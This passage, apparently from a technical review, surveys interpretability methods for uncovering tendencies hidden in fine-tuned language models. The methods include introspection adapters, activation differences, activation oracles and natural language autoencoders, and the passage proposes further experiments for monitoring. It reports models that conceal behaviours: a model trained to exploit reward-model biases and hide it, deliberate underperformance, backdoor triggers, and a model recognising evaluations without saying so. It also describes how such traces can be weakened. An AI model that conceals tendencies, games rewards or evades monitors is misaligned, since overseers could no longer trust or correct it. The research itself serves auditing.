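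In Diff Interpretation Tuning and Introspection Adapters, the adapter and the question are the same for every test model, so neither can explain why one model reports basketball and another reports something else. The information in a correct report has to come from the fine-tuned weights. This is strong evidence that weights can contain information that no text states, and that extra computation can extract it. But it doesn't show whether the model could use this information to describe itself without the adapter.

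Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter mainly elicits an ability the model already has. In their tests on Qwen3-14B, adding a single fixed vector at one layer increased the rate of correct descriptions to 2.38 times the rate without an adapter. A rank-1 adapter on one layer achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. One vector can't contain a translation from hundreds of possible weight changes into English, so the model must already do at least some of that translation. However, Qwen3 models without an adapter described fewer than 10% of behaviours correctly in a similar test, so the rate with the vector was probably still modest.

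They also looked for signs of a behaviour inside a model without an adapter, using the logit lens, which converts activations from earlier layers into words with the matrix the model uses after its last layer. The model had learned to add a caution label about hazards and protective gear to every sentence. While it answered a question about itself, words related to this behaviour appeared in the middle layers but faded before the last layer.

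This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems. The behaviour had no trigger, so the model had learned to add caution labels to all its replies, including this one. The activations may have reflected preparation to write the next label rather than knowledge of the habit. Finding such words for a behaviour that the question didn't elicit would be more convincing.

Other results suggest that training teaches the adapter specific mappings from weights to descriptions. Training on more categories of behaviour helped, whereas one might be enough if training only switched on a general ability. Increasing the number of categories from one to seven raised the share of correct descriptions from 20.5% to 64.4% on new behaviours from familiar categories. On AuditBench, the share rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then levelled off. When the adapter correctly detected deliberate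 underperformance, it often described a password like those in its training data, although the tested models had no password.

The introspection adapter also depends on how the developer fine-tuned the model. When Kutsyk and Zieliński trained the French-phrase behaviour with a larger adapter that covered fewer layers, the introspection adapter's hits fell from 100% to 10% of questions. Including the missing layers didn't help, which suggests that the other settings caused the drop. The introspection adapter therefore seems to rely on the form of the weight changes as well as the behaviour they produce. Goel and colleagues' adapter was less sensitive to the fine-tuning method. They trained it on rank-1 changes, but it also worked on larger ones, and to some extent when fine-tuning had changed all of a model's weights.

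Shenoy and colleagues also tested behaviours that the original model had before they trained the adapter. Training never rewarded the adapter for reporting these behaviours, yet the two models tested described them in 8% and 10% of responses with the adapter and in none without it. This isn't yet good evidence of a general ability to self-report, because the adapter often reports behaviours that a model doesn't have. That would require comparing these rates with how often the adapter reports the same two behaviours in a model that lacks them.

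SAR gives the model more help, because its behaviour direction comes from fine-tuning prompts. Many of these contain the trigger, so the direction can carry information that the activations express only when the behaviour is active. Replacing it with a random direction eliminated correct reports. But SAR does more than paraphrase the training data. When Kutsyk and Zieliński applied it to checkpoints from different stages of training on the French-switching task, it got hits on at most 8% of questions before the model had properly learned to respond to the trigger, and on more than half afterwards.

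Whether an adapter creates access to a tendency may depend on whether the tendency is always active. Bozoukov and colleagues' models could describe their risk-taking without help, so an adapter for a tendency like that may only need to strengthen an existing answer. Goel and colleagues' models had almost no ability to name their hidden topics when asked without the code, so their adapter must do more. It may change the activations so that the fine-tuned weights respond as if the code were present. The model would then start to produce its hidden topic, and the adapter would only have to turn this into a report. Adding the code to 20 ordinary questions revealed the topics about as well as the adapter did, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't confirm it.

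## Reading trained tendencies from activations on unrelated text

Direct questions and self-report adapters both add something to the model's computation, so their success doesn't show whether a tendency affects the activations when nobody asks about it. A researcher can test this by running the model on unrelated text and examining its activations. If training added the same vector $d$ to every activation, a researcher who still has the original model can find $d$ by subtracting the original model's activations from the trained model's, even though a probe on the trained model alone can't use it.

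### Subtracting the original model's activations

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tried this on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and six had learned to give bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports. Another six had learned to play Taboo, in which the model hints at a secret word without saying it. The last had been fine-tuned only on numbers, from which it had acquired a preference for cats.

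The researchers ran the original and fine-tuned versions of each model on the same 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. They recorded the middle-layer activations on the first five tokens, subtracted the original model's from the fine-tuned model's, and averaged the differences at each position $j$:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[h_j(x_n; W_1) - h_j(x_n; W_0)\right].$$

Here $W_0$ and $W_1$ are the weights before and after fine-tuning, and $N$ is 10,000. Averaging keeps only what the differences share across texts. If training had added $d$ to every activation, $\bar\delta_j$ would equal $d$.

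They then decoded the average difference into words using the logit lens and Patchscope, which worked better. Patchscope inserts a vector at the last token of a prompt that pairs each of several words with itself. This pattern leads the model to continue with words that match the inserted vector. For the model that preferred cats, the top ten tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Depending on the model and the kind of training, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens at the most informative position were relevant.

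They also steered each fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of $\bar\delta_j$ to its activations while it responded to ordinary requests. When they asked a steered model trained on risky financial advice for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about tripling the risk and buying high-growth stocks.

To measure how much the decoded tokens and steered replies reveal, Minder and colleagues gave them to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. Other agents could only chat with the two models, without steering. A separate language model graded the agents' conclusions from 1 to 5.

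| Agent | Prompts it could send | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The 91% success rate is impressive, but the agent needed only a rough idea of the training to earn a grade of 2. For a model with false beliefs about baking, identifying the subject as baking was enough. For a model that gives bad medical advice, the agent had to identify either the medical subject or the bad advice. Without sending any prompts, it reliably noticed something wrong with the training data or the behaviour in only three of the six bad-advice models. The trace therefore seems to reveal the subject of the training more readily than the behaviour the model learned. An auditor looking for deception about one company's products might discover only that the training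 concerned that company.

### When narrow training exaggerates the trace

These models may be unusually easy to read. Each training set covered one narrow subject, so a model could improve its predictions by leaning towards that subject all the time, whatever it was reading. Minder and colleagues suspected this, and tested it by removing the shift. If $u$ is the direction of the average difference, scaled to length one, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation with

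$$\tilde h = h(x;W_1) - \left[u \cdot \big(h(x;W_1) - h(x;W_0)\big)\right]u.$$

Restoring the original model's value along $u$, while leaving the rest of the activation unchanged, worsened predictions on the fine-tuning documents in all three models tested. On ordinary web text, it improved the predictions of a Qwen model and a Llama model. It slightly worsened a Gemma model's predictions, but replacing that model's activations along other directions had a similar effect. The shift along $u$ therefore looks like overfitting, at least in Qwen and Llama, because it helps on the fine-tuning documents and hurts on ordinary web text.

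They also retrained models on the same 40,000 documents about a false fact, mixed with varying amounts of ordinary web text. Adding one ordinary document for every ten about the false fact made the trace much weaker. With equal amounts of each, no agent's average grade exceeded 2. With twice as much ordinary text, steering barely changed how much the replies resembled the fine-tuning documents. The small Llama model lost its trace after the smallest addition, but it also learned the false facts less well. The Qwen and Gemma models showed much less of this trade-off. A model can therefore learn a false fact while leaving little trace that this method can detect.

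The team found little or no readable trace of broader training when they compared models before and after ordinary chat training. But narrow training remained readable even when the comparison also included chat training. In a test on five false facts in each of two model families, the agent did about as well when the team instead subtracted activations from the model before chat training. This may depend on the order of training, since the narrow training came last.

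The average difference may shrink even if fine-tuning still affects activations on unrelated text. In a rank-1 adapter, the extra output for input $x$ is $\alpha(a \cdot x)b$. Averaged over many texts, this becomes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\alpha(a \cdot x_n)\,b = \alpha(a \cdot \bar x)\,b,$$

where $\bar x$ is the average input. This average can be zero because $a \cdot x$ is close to zero on every unrelated text, which is what a narrow trigger would produce. But it can also be zero because $a \cdot x$ is positive on some texts and negative on others. In that case every activation has changed, and the method of Minder and colleagues misses it. Their mixing results therefore show that a constant shift can largely disappear, but not that activations on unrelated text contain no trace at all.

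### Oracles that answer questions about activations

Decoding a vector into single tokens limits what a researcher can learn from it. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take activations as input and answer questions about them in words. Each oracle starts as a copy of the model it will read. The researchers add each activation $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$ at a placeholder token in an early layer, scaled to the same length:

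$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

The rest of the oracle's prompt is an ordinary question, such as whether the text is positive. The training data contained about a million examples of three kinds: questions about instructions in the target model's system prompt, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks that required predicting the words immediately before or after those whose activations the oracle received. All the activations came from the original model. The researchers then applied the oracle to fine-tuned copies of that model without further training, so it had no chance to learn what the fine-tuning had added.

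One test used 20 Taboo models. General chat made up 90% of their fine-tuning data, to keep the fine-tuning from leaving an exaggerated trace. The oracle identified the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The prompts that produced the activations never stated the word, so the oracle must have used something the weights contributed. But the prompts were related to the secret, because they tried to get the model to reveal it, and they may have caused the model to represent the word in its activations.

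In a second test, closer to the question here, Karvonen and colleagues gave the oracle the differences between original and fine-tuned activations on innocuous prompts and asked it to describe what was happening in the text. The training data for the six fine-tuned models was half chat and half bad financial, medical or sporting advice. An agent that read the oracle's replies scored an average of 2 out of 5, the same as an agent using the steering and decoding methods of Minder and colleagues. Both did only slightly better than agents without access to activations. A score of 2 meant identifying the subject of the training. Higher scores may not have been possible, because most of these models behaved normally outside that subject.

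The oracle is at least much simpler to use. It needs only the difference vectors and a fixed question, whereas Minder and colleagues' method tunes the steering strength over about 100 trial replies. But the oracle's answers are often wrong, and its training did not teach it to express uncertainty.

### A probe that finds the word and an oracle that misses it

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, compared activation oracles with linear probes. They fine-tuned 20 copies of Qwen3-8B, each to hide one of five words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book). For each word, two copies learned to give helpful hints and two learned to refuse requests for the secret word. One copy in each pair trained only on Taboo data, and the other on an equal mixture of Taboo data and ordinary instructions.

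They then asked all the copies unrelated questions, such as what 15 times 27 is, and averaged the activations over each reply. They used a linear probe to identify which of the five words the model was hiding, or whether it was the original model. The probe was 98.3% to 99.7% accurate, depending on the layer, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

The probe separates models rather than prompts, because every prompt given to the same model has the same label. For example, every arithmetic question is labelled "leaf" in one model and "moon" in another. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that a hidden word is linearly represented on unrelated text.

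It is also unclear whether the probe detects the word. Its training and test data both included activations from the same 20 models. Fine-tuning may have left an arbitrary mark on each model, and the probe could have learned which marks go with "leaf". With thousands of numbers in each activation and only 21 models to tell apart, a linear probe could easily do this. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge the problem and describe the result as evidence that each model has a reliable signature, not that all models hiding the word share a representation of it.

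The evidence is stronger when the prompt concerns the game. In another test, the researchers trained probes on one combination of prompt type and fine-tuning method and tested them on others. Many of these comparisons involved models the probe had not been trained on, and the researchers report that the probes transferred broadly, but this test left out the unrelated questions. They also applied the logit lens to the average difference in activations from the original model. The hidden word ranked high when a cooperative model was giving hints. It ranked lower on unrelated questions, and for some groups of models its rank was close to that of a shuffled baseline.

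Oracles were worse at naming hidden words when they were trained on activations from a model that hides one, although this training should have helped. In cooperative models with only Taboo training, an oracle trained on the original model's activations named the hidden word 94% of the time, averaged over the kinds of prompt. The figure was 71% for oracles trained on a model hiding a different word and 35% for those trained on a model hiding the same word. The extra drop was specific to that word. When Bersia and Gaintseva trained a model to hide both "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracle gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", and the "moon" oracle did the reverse.

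The information still reached these oracles. Linear probes on the oracles' own activations could identify the hidden word far better than chance, even when the oracles didn't name it. Removing the oracles' extra weights from a group of middle layers also made the correct word more likely. Again, a probe found information that a model's answer missed, but this time the model was the one meant to read the activations.

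Bersia and Gaintseva don't identify exactly what causes the blind spot, but the training data suggests an explanation. All of the oracles trained on the same questions, which had nothing to do with Taboo. For the "leaf" oracle, any trace of "leaf" was present in every example and never helped with the answer, so the oracle may have learned to ignore it. If so, training an oracle on the model under investigation could teach it to overlook the tendency an auditor wants to find.

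### Descriptions that must reconstruct the activation

An oracle also needs someone to ask the right question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic removed this requirement. They trained a pair of models, both of which start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives one activation $h$ and writes a description $z$ of up to a few hundred words. The reconstructor $R$ receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training rewards the pair for making the squared error $\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$ small. The researchers measure success as

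$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect reconstruction. The pair first practised on text summaries written by another Claude model, which gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, and many contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the descriptions to generate hypotheses, which they check by other means.

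This worked well in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6. An early version sometimes replied in Russian or another foreign language to an English prompt. The descriptions mentioned the foreign language long before the model used it, often before the prompt contained any plausible clue. The team suspected, and later found, faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. The activations revealed a trained tendency that nobody had thought to ask about, although the prompts were ones that triggered it.

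The descriptions also suggested that Opus 4.6 recognised evaluations without saying so. The team took 50 random tokens from each reply and flagged the transcript if any of their descriptions indicated that the model thought it was being tested. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of these the model never mentioned being tested. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing evaluations. The rate rose when they steered the model towards recognising a test and fell when they steered it away. In one evaluation, the model mentioned being tested more often than the descriptions did, so the method also misses cases.

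Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer this to asking the model a follow-up question, because a question lets the model combine clues that it hadn't combined while writing its reply. The same concern applies to prompted probes. The verbalizer sees only a single activation, so they speculate that it is less able to add inferences of its own. But it is a full language model with its own weights, so it could still add some.

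That possibility matters most for their test on a trained tendency. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained on synthetic documents about a fictional Oxford study of biases in reward models, and had then learned to exploit many of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. The team trained the verbalizer on general text that didn't mention the study. Its descriptions still referred to reward-model biases on generic prompts, such as a question about the model's hidden goal, and sometimes named the Oxford study. Agents given the verbalizer could identify the root cause of the target's behaviour without seeing any of its training data, but the verbalizer didn't significantly help them find more of the individual behaviours. A verbalizer for a later layer described specific biases but not the general idea of exploiting a reward model.

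The verbalizer in this test started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the Oxford study. The activation may have contained this information, or it may only have prompted the verbalizer to recall it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their training seems to elicit the model's latent knowledge, which fits either explanation. The difference may not matter much to an auditor, because the tool found the problem, but it matters for deciding whether the information was in the activations.

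### Whose knowledge a description contains

In *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested for privileged information, which someone can get only by inspecting the model's internals and not from the input text. Their first test used questions about familiar facts, such as a country's currency. A trained reader with access to a Llama model's activations was 64% accurate on average, the same as the Llama model itself when it saw only the text. With a Ministral model, accuracy was 61% from the activations and 68% from the text.

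They then trained a model to reconstruct the original text from activations, and had an ordinary language model answer the questions from the reconstruction. With activations from every token, this method did about as well as the trained reader on most tasks. A good description may therefore reflect little more than the input text and what the reader already knows.

To test whether the readers could recover knowledge that only the target had, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the target on biographies of invented people. The readers did reasonably well when a person's tastes matched stereotypes associated with their name. When the researchers shuffled the tastes between people, accuracy mostly fell to near zero, and the answers fitted the stereotypes better than the facts the target had learned. When both the people and their tastes were entirely made up, every reader scored zero. In a larger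 version of this last test, even a reader that had also learned about invented people scored zero. A linear probe averaged 25%, compared with 10% for guessing, so the activations did contain some of the information that the readers missed.

Activation oracles do somewhat better on this kind of test. Karvonen and colleagues made a version with 100 invented people and shuffled facts, and gave the oracle activations on the words "My name is" followed by a name. The oracle's accuracy rose from about 5% without training to 14% with it on open-weight models, and reached 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles were made from the model before it learned about these people, so the extra accuracy presumably came from the activations. The activation-difference method also has a safeguard, because random web text contains no clue about how a particular model was fine-tuned.

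The autoencoder test on Haiku 3.5 has no such safeguard. A verbalizer that started as the ordinary Haiku 3.5 would not know about the Oxford study, so it could name the study only if the activations carried that information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their verbalizers work well across differently fine-tuned versions of a model, but say they didn't study this carefully.

### The trace and the tendency behind it

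Even when activations contain a trace of a tendency, most of the detail may remain in the weights. In Karvonen and colleagues' test, the fine-tuned models correctly answered over 80% of open-ended questions about the invented people. The oracle recovered far less from activations on a name alone. One explanation is that the name brings only some of the facts into the activations, and a question brings in the fact it asks about. But the size of this gap is uncertain, because the oracle makes mistakes of its own and the models scored near chance when the same questions required a yes or no.

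Steering raises a similar issue. Minder and colleagues added the average difference to the fine-tuned model's activations, and its replies came to resemble the fine-tuning documents. This vector may represent little more than a subject, such as baking, while the fine-tuned weights supply what the model learned about it. Adding the same vector to the original model would help show how much it contributes by itself.

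A constant trace is useful mainly to an auditor who has the original model or a set of comparable models. Monitoring a single deployed model requires a signal that changes when the tendency becomes active, such as the one the sleeper-agent probe found once the trigger was in the prompt. Fine-tuning on varied data can also make the constant trace hard to find, even though the model keeps what it learned. In theory, training can even produce a conditional behaviour that no efficient method can find without the trigger. An auditor who finds nothing on unrelated text therefore can't conclude that the weights contain no hidden tendency.

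## Experiments that could separate the possibilities

Experiments need to change one part of the process at a time to distinguish the four cases (linear, nonlinear or scattered, computed on request, and constant). The five designs below are proposals that combine published methods, and no published study seems to have run any of them in full.

The toy example helps predict what each experiment should find. In it, a model misreports a document whenever the document's language matches the user's, and the monitor reads the activations before the reply begins. Suppose a developer made this model by fine-tuning an ordinary one and still has the original.

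### Give every reader the same chance

A fairer comparison than Tillman and Mossing's would keep the conversation in its original format and append the question to a copy of the cache, so that both methods start from identical activations.

Researchers would then train four probes on the same labelled conversations. A linear probe would pool over all the original tokens, learning how much weight to give each one. A nonlinear probe would do the same with a small hidden layer. A prompted linear probe would pool over the tokens of the monitoring question, and a control probe would pool over an unrelated sentence of the same length. Researchers would select from the same layers for all four probes and make the same number of tuning attempts for each. This would match only the parts that researchers train, because the prompted probe also benefits from further computation with the model's weights,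 which is the effect under test.

If the label is already linearly represented, the pooled linear probe should approach the prompted probe's performance as the number of labels grows. It may also do so if linear evidence is scattered over several tokens. If the model has stored its conclusion nonlinearly, only the nonlinear probe should approach that performance. If the model applies the rule only when asked, neither probe should.

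The main confound is that a nonlinear probe can learn the rule itself. To control for this, researchers can train the same probe, with the same labels, on the original model's activations. The original model doesn't misreport documents, so it is unlikely to compute whether the languages match. If the probe does equally well on both models, its success isn't evidence that the fine-tuned model had applied the rule. When both probes are nearly perfect, researchers can still compare how many labels each needed, since a probe should need fewer if the model has already combined the information about the two languages.

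The closest precedent is David and Fomin's ladder of suffixes, which they tested with both single-token and pooling probes. But their probes predict whether a prompt is malicious, which is a property of the text rather than of the model's behaviour.

### Erase the direction and ask again

If a model answers a question about its behaviour just by reading information already present along a linear direction in its activations, removing that direction before asking the question should make the answer worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) developed a general test of this kind in *Amnesic Probing*, removing a property from a model's activations and measuring the effect on its behaviour.

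They kept training linear classifiers and removing the directions these used until a new classifier did at most one point better than always guessing the most common label. Removing a single direction $w$ from an activation $h$ means computing

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

which makes $w \cdot \tilde h$ zero for every text. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions, because any large enough change to the activations will harm a model. In a second control, they supplied the erased property explicitly and retrained the final part of the model. If performance recovered, the loss of that property could account for the damage.

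Removing information about broad parts of speech from BERT's activations required removing 264 directions, and lowered the accuracy of word prediction from 94.1% to 61.9%. Removing random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. A probe could also tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, but removing that information didn't hurt word prediction. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no relation to how much the model relied on the property.

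Repeatedly removing directions can do so much damage that the results can't be interpreted. For grammatical dependencies, Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 directions. This lowered accuracy to 7.1%, but removing 738 random directions lowered it to 12.3%.

*LEACE* (2023), which takes its name from its method of least-squares concept erasure, makes a much smaller change. It proves that no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation. For a yes-or-no label, let $\delta$ be the difference between the two classes' average activations, $\mu$ the overall average, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which records how the activation's coordinates vary together. If $\Sigma$ is invertible, the erasure formula reduces to

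$$r(h) = h - \frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta.$$

This moves both class averages to $\mu$ with the smallest change to the activations, measured by mean squared distance, that an affine map can achieve. Erasing part-of-speech information from BERT this way removed 17 dimensions, while twenty rounds of the earlier method removed 360.

In the toy example, $\delta$ is already zero. When the languages match, $a$ and $b$ are both $+1$ or both $-1$, so each averages to zero across those conversations, as it does across the conversations where the languages differ. There is nothing to erase, and the model can still combine $a$ with $b$ to answer a later question. The test can identify information that the model reads from a linear direction when it answers, but it can't distinguish a nonlinear representation from a rule that the model applies only when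 asked.

### Why erasure must cover every layer

At each layer, the question's tokens attend to keys and values computed from the original tokens' activations at that depth. If a researcher erases a property only at layer 20, the question's tokens can still get it at layer 10, and layers after 20 can rebuild it. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information at any one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the later layers lost only about 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy.

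To prevent this, *LEACE* erases the property at the first layer, computes the next layer from the edited activations, fits a new eraser there, and repeats this through the last layer. In LLaMA-7B, erasing parts of speech this way raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. Fitting all the erasers on the unedited model and applying them together may fail, because each edit changes the activations that later erasers receive.

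A monitoring test could use a less invasive variation. Researchers would leave the passage's own computation unchanged and edit only the copies of its activations that the model uses when processing the question. These copies never feed into the passage's later layers, so researchers could fit the erasers separately. They should then retrain pooled probes on the edited copies before asking the question, because information can remain at particular tokens even when the averages over all tokens are equal.

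A large drop in the prompted probe's score, compared with random erasure, would be good evidence that the answer relied on a linear direction. If the score stays high, the result is harder to interpret. When researchers erase the direction for violence from "Bob punches Joe", the activations still identify the word "punches", and the question may cause the model to work out again that the passage is violent. A high score therefore doesn't show that the direction was absent, or that the model wouldn't normally have used it.

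### Swap the passage's cache between related models

Erasure tests whether a model needs some information. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains, activation patching tests whether the information is sufficient for a behaviour. Researchers usually patch between two texts, but can also patch between two models.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced cross-model activation patching to compare Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions of it. Each prompt listed the object in each of seven boxes, and the model had to name the contents of one box. Llama-7B was 66% accurate, and two versions trained on arithmetic were 82% accurate. In Llama-7B, 72 attention heads alone recovered the model's full accuracy, and the same heads recovered 88% to 89% of the arithmetic models' accuracy. Patching activations from these heads in the fine-tuned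 models into Llama-7B improved its performance, so its weights could use activations that another version had produced.

This works only if the models arrange information in compatible ways. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) transferred ordinary linear probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have activations of the same length and the same number of layers, but the probes performed at chance. A swap between unrelated models would probably fail for the same reason, whatever the passage's activations contained.

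The proposed test uses the original model, with weights $W_0$, and the fine-tuned model, with weights $W_1$. One model processes the passage $x$ and produces its cache $K(x; W_p)$. The same model or the other one then processes the question $q$, and a newly trained linear probe reads

$$h\big(q \mid K(x; W_p);\, W_q\big), \qquad W_p, W_q \in \{W_0, W_1\}.$$

In the most informative of the four combinations, the fine-tuned model processes the passage and the original model processes the question. If the label is more readable here than when the original processes both, the fine-tuned model must have put something useful into the passage's activations. We should expect this whether the representation is linear or nonlinear, although the original may be worse at passing on a nonlinear one. If the fine-tuned model applies the rule only when asked, the label should be readable only when that model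 processes the question.

Success with the opposite combination, in which the original model processes the passage, is weaker evidence, because the fine-tuned model may normally reach its conclusion while reading the passage but still be able to work it out from the original model's cache.

Loos and Eberle (2026) provide the closest precedent in *KV-Cache Patching*. They fine-tuned three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on each of 12 tasks, then swapped caches between the original and fine-tuned versions. The original model generally picked up habits such as always replying in German when it used the fine-tuned model's cache, and the fine-tuned model mostly lost them when it used the original's. Sycophancy and harmful advice also transferred substantially, but abilities such as extracting structured records mostly stayed with the model that wrote the answer.

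This suggests that a tendency that is always active can affect the activations on ordinary prompts enough to change another model's behaviour. But the original models could already write German, so the cache may only have prompted them to do so. The tendencies also had no narrow trigger, and Loos and Eberle found that models relied less on their cache after more aggressive fine-tuning.

Much of the effect came from a few tokens in the system prompt and the formatting around the user's message, which were the same in every training example. A monitoring test should therefore compare swapping the whole cache with swapping only the cache entries for the user's own text.

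The main confound is damage from mismatched activations. Swapping usually left replies coherent, but in one of Loos and Eberle's tasks, 17% to 41% of replies collapsed into repetition when the fine-tuned model used the original model's cache throughout. Researchers could check for damage by asking each combination a neutral question about the document, such as its date. They could also repeat the swap with a model that had equally extensive but harmless fine-tuning.

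### Change the behaviour and keep the texts

A probe that predicts a model's behaviour may only be recognising something in the text. To rule this out, a developer could fine-tune two copies of the model with opposite rules. One misreports the document when the languages match, and the other when they differ. Every conversation then has opposite labels in the two models. A reader that depends only on the text ranks the conversations the same way for both, so

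$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{second model}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{first model}}.$$

A text classifier that scores 0.9 on one model must therefore score 0.1 on the other, so it can't use topic, length or obscurity to do well on both. More realistic fine-tuning would change only some labels, and researchers would report results separately for the texts whose labels changed.

Researchers would next apply the first model's probe to the second model unchanged, train a new probe on the second model, and collect self-reports about the same conversations. If the old linear probe predicts the second model's behaviour, both models represent the upcoming behaviour in a similar direction. If only a new linear probe works, the information is linear but the direction has changed. If standard probes fail but prompted probes or self-reports succeed, the model probably applies its rule when asked about its behaviour.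 That would extend the result of Binder and colleagues, whose models still predicted their own behaviour after further training had changed it.

A new nonlinear probe needs the same control as before, because it could learn the second model's rule from the conversations. Fine-tuning may also change how a model answers questions in general, so the self-report test should include questions about behaviours that training didn't change.

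Researchers need both old and new probes. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models and applied them to two successors of each, an instruction-tuned version and a version trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC on the main test set changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

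This is less surprising than it sounds. Suppose the scores in each class follow a bell curve of the same width. The separation between the classes, measured in those widths, is

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the activations form equally round clouds and only the direction rotates, by an angle $\theta$, an old probe keeps a share $\cos\theta$ of the separation. At 30 degrees it keeps about 87%, which would lower an AUROC of 0.93 only to about 0.90. The probes on the reasoning models did better than their angles predicted, keeping 88% to 98% of the separation that a new probe found.

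However, these labels describe the prompt, and Tsatsos didn't measure what the models did with it. The result shows that a probe can still work after fine-tuning when the text's meaning stays the same, but not whether its output would change with the model's behaviour.

Bakker and Louizos did test labels that concern each model's own behaviour. To transfer probes between unrelated models, they described each text by how similar its activations were to those on several hundred shared example texts, or anchors. They joined the activations from all layers into one long vector $g(x)$, and measured the angle to the same vector for each anchor $a_k$:

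$$r_k(x) = \arccos\left(\frac{g(x) \cdot g(a_k)}{\lVert g(x) \rVert\,\lVert g(a_k) \rVert}\right).$$

The list of angles has the same length and order for every model, so a probe trained on one model can run on another. In one task, probes used the first 128 tokens of a solution to predict whether a model would get a maths problem right. Probes transferred among four models had an average AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.818 for probes trained and tested on the same model. But probes transferred to GPT-OSS-20B scored only 0.524, while probes trained on it scored about 0.785.

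An old probe may fail even if the information is still there. Its success in this task could also just reflect the difficulty of the maths problems, since the same ones are hard for many models. Testing models that follow opposite rules would rule out that explanation.

### Implant a tendency with a known trigger

None of the designs so far shows whether a tendency leaves a trace when nothing triggers it. To test this, a developer could train, say, ten models to have the tendency and ten controls to behave honestly, using the same documents and trigger phrases for both groups. Researchers would then apply every kind of reader to texts with and without the trigger. They would train the readers on some of the models and test them on others, so that a probe couldn't succeed by relying on marks that fine-tuning left on particular models.

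Let $\bar s_{mt}$ be a reader's average score, where $m$ is 1 for models with the tendency and $t$ is 1 for texts with the trigger. Two differences summarise the results:

$$C = \bar s_{10} - \bar s_{00}, \qquad D = (\bar s_{11} - \bar s_{10}) - (\bar s_{01} - \bar s_{00}).$$

$C$ measures the trace on texts without the trigger. $D$ measures how much more strongly the trigger affects models that have the tendency than models that don't. A probe that detects only the trigger's wording should have a $D$ near zero, because the same words appear in the controls' texts. The uncertainty should reflect the number of models rather than the number of prompts, because more prompts to one model don't provide evidence about other models.

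If the upcoming behaviour is linearly represented, $D$ should be large for a standard probe. If the model applies its rule only on request, $D$ should appear only after the model is asked a question. If the constant tendency is represented, $C$ should appear after a general question about the model's behaviour, or in standard activations if training left a common shift. The main confound is that deliberately implanted tendencies may leave larger marks than those from ordinary training.

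The sleeper-agent experiments are the closest precedent for comparing triggered and untriggered texts, and they included a model without the backdoor. A different precedent is more useful for the self-reports.

### Check that there is something to report

A model that fails to describe one of its tendencies may lack accessible information about it, or may have the information but not express it. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, separated these possibilities for temporary changes to a model's activations. Ferrara altered one part of the computation, such as the activations at layer 16, while a model processed a benchmark question, then asked the model whether anything had changed. Matched sham runs omitted the alteration.

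None of the eight open-weight models could reliably tell real changes from shams. For the two models with the most data, 11,216 pairs of real and sham runs gave an AUROC of about 0.5007, where chance is 0.5. But linear probes on the same layer distinguished real changes from shams with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% in Mistral-7B. At later layers, probes made no errors on 48 held-out examples. Ferrara also fine-tuned a copy of the Qwen model to report such changes, and it was right in all 200 test runs, so the procedure could detect accurate reports.

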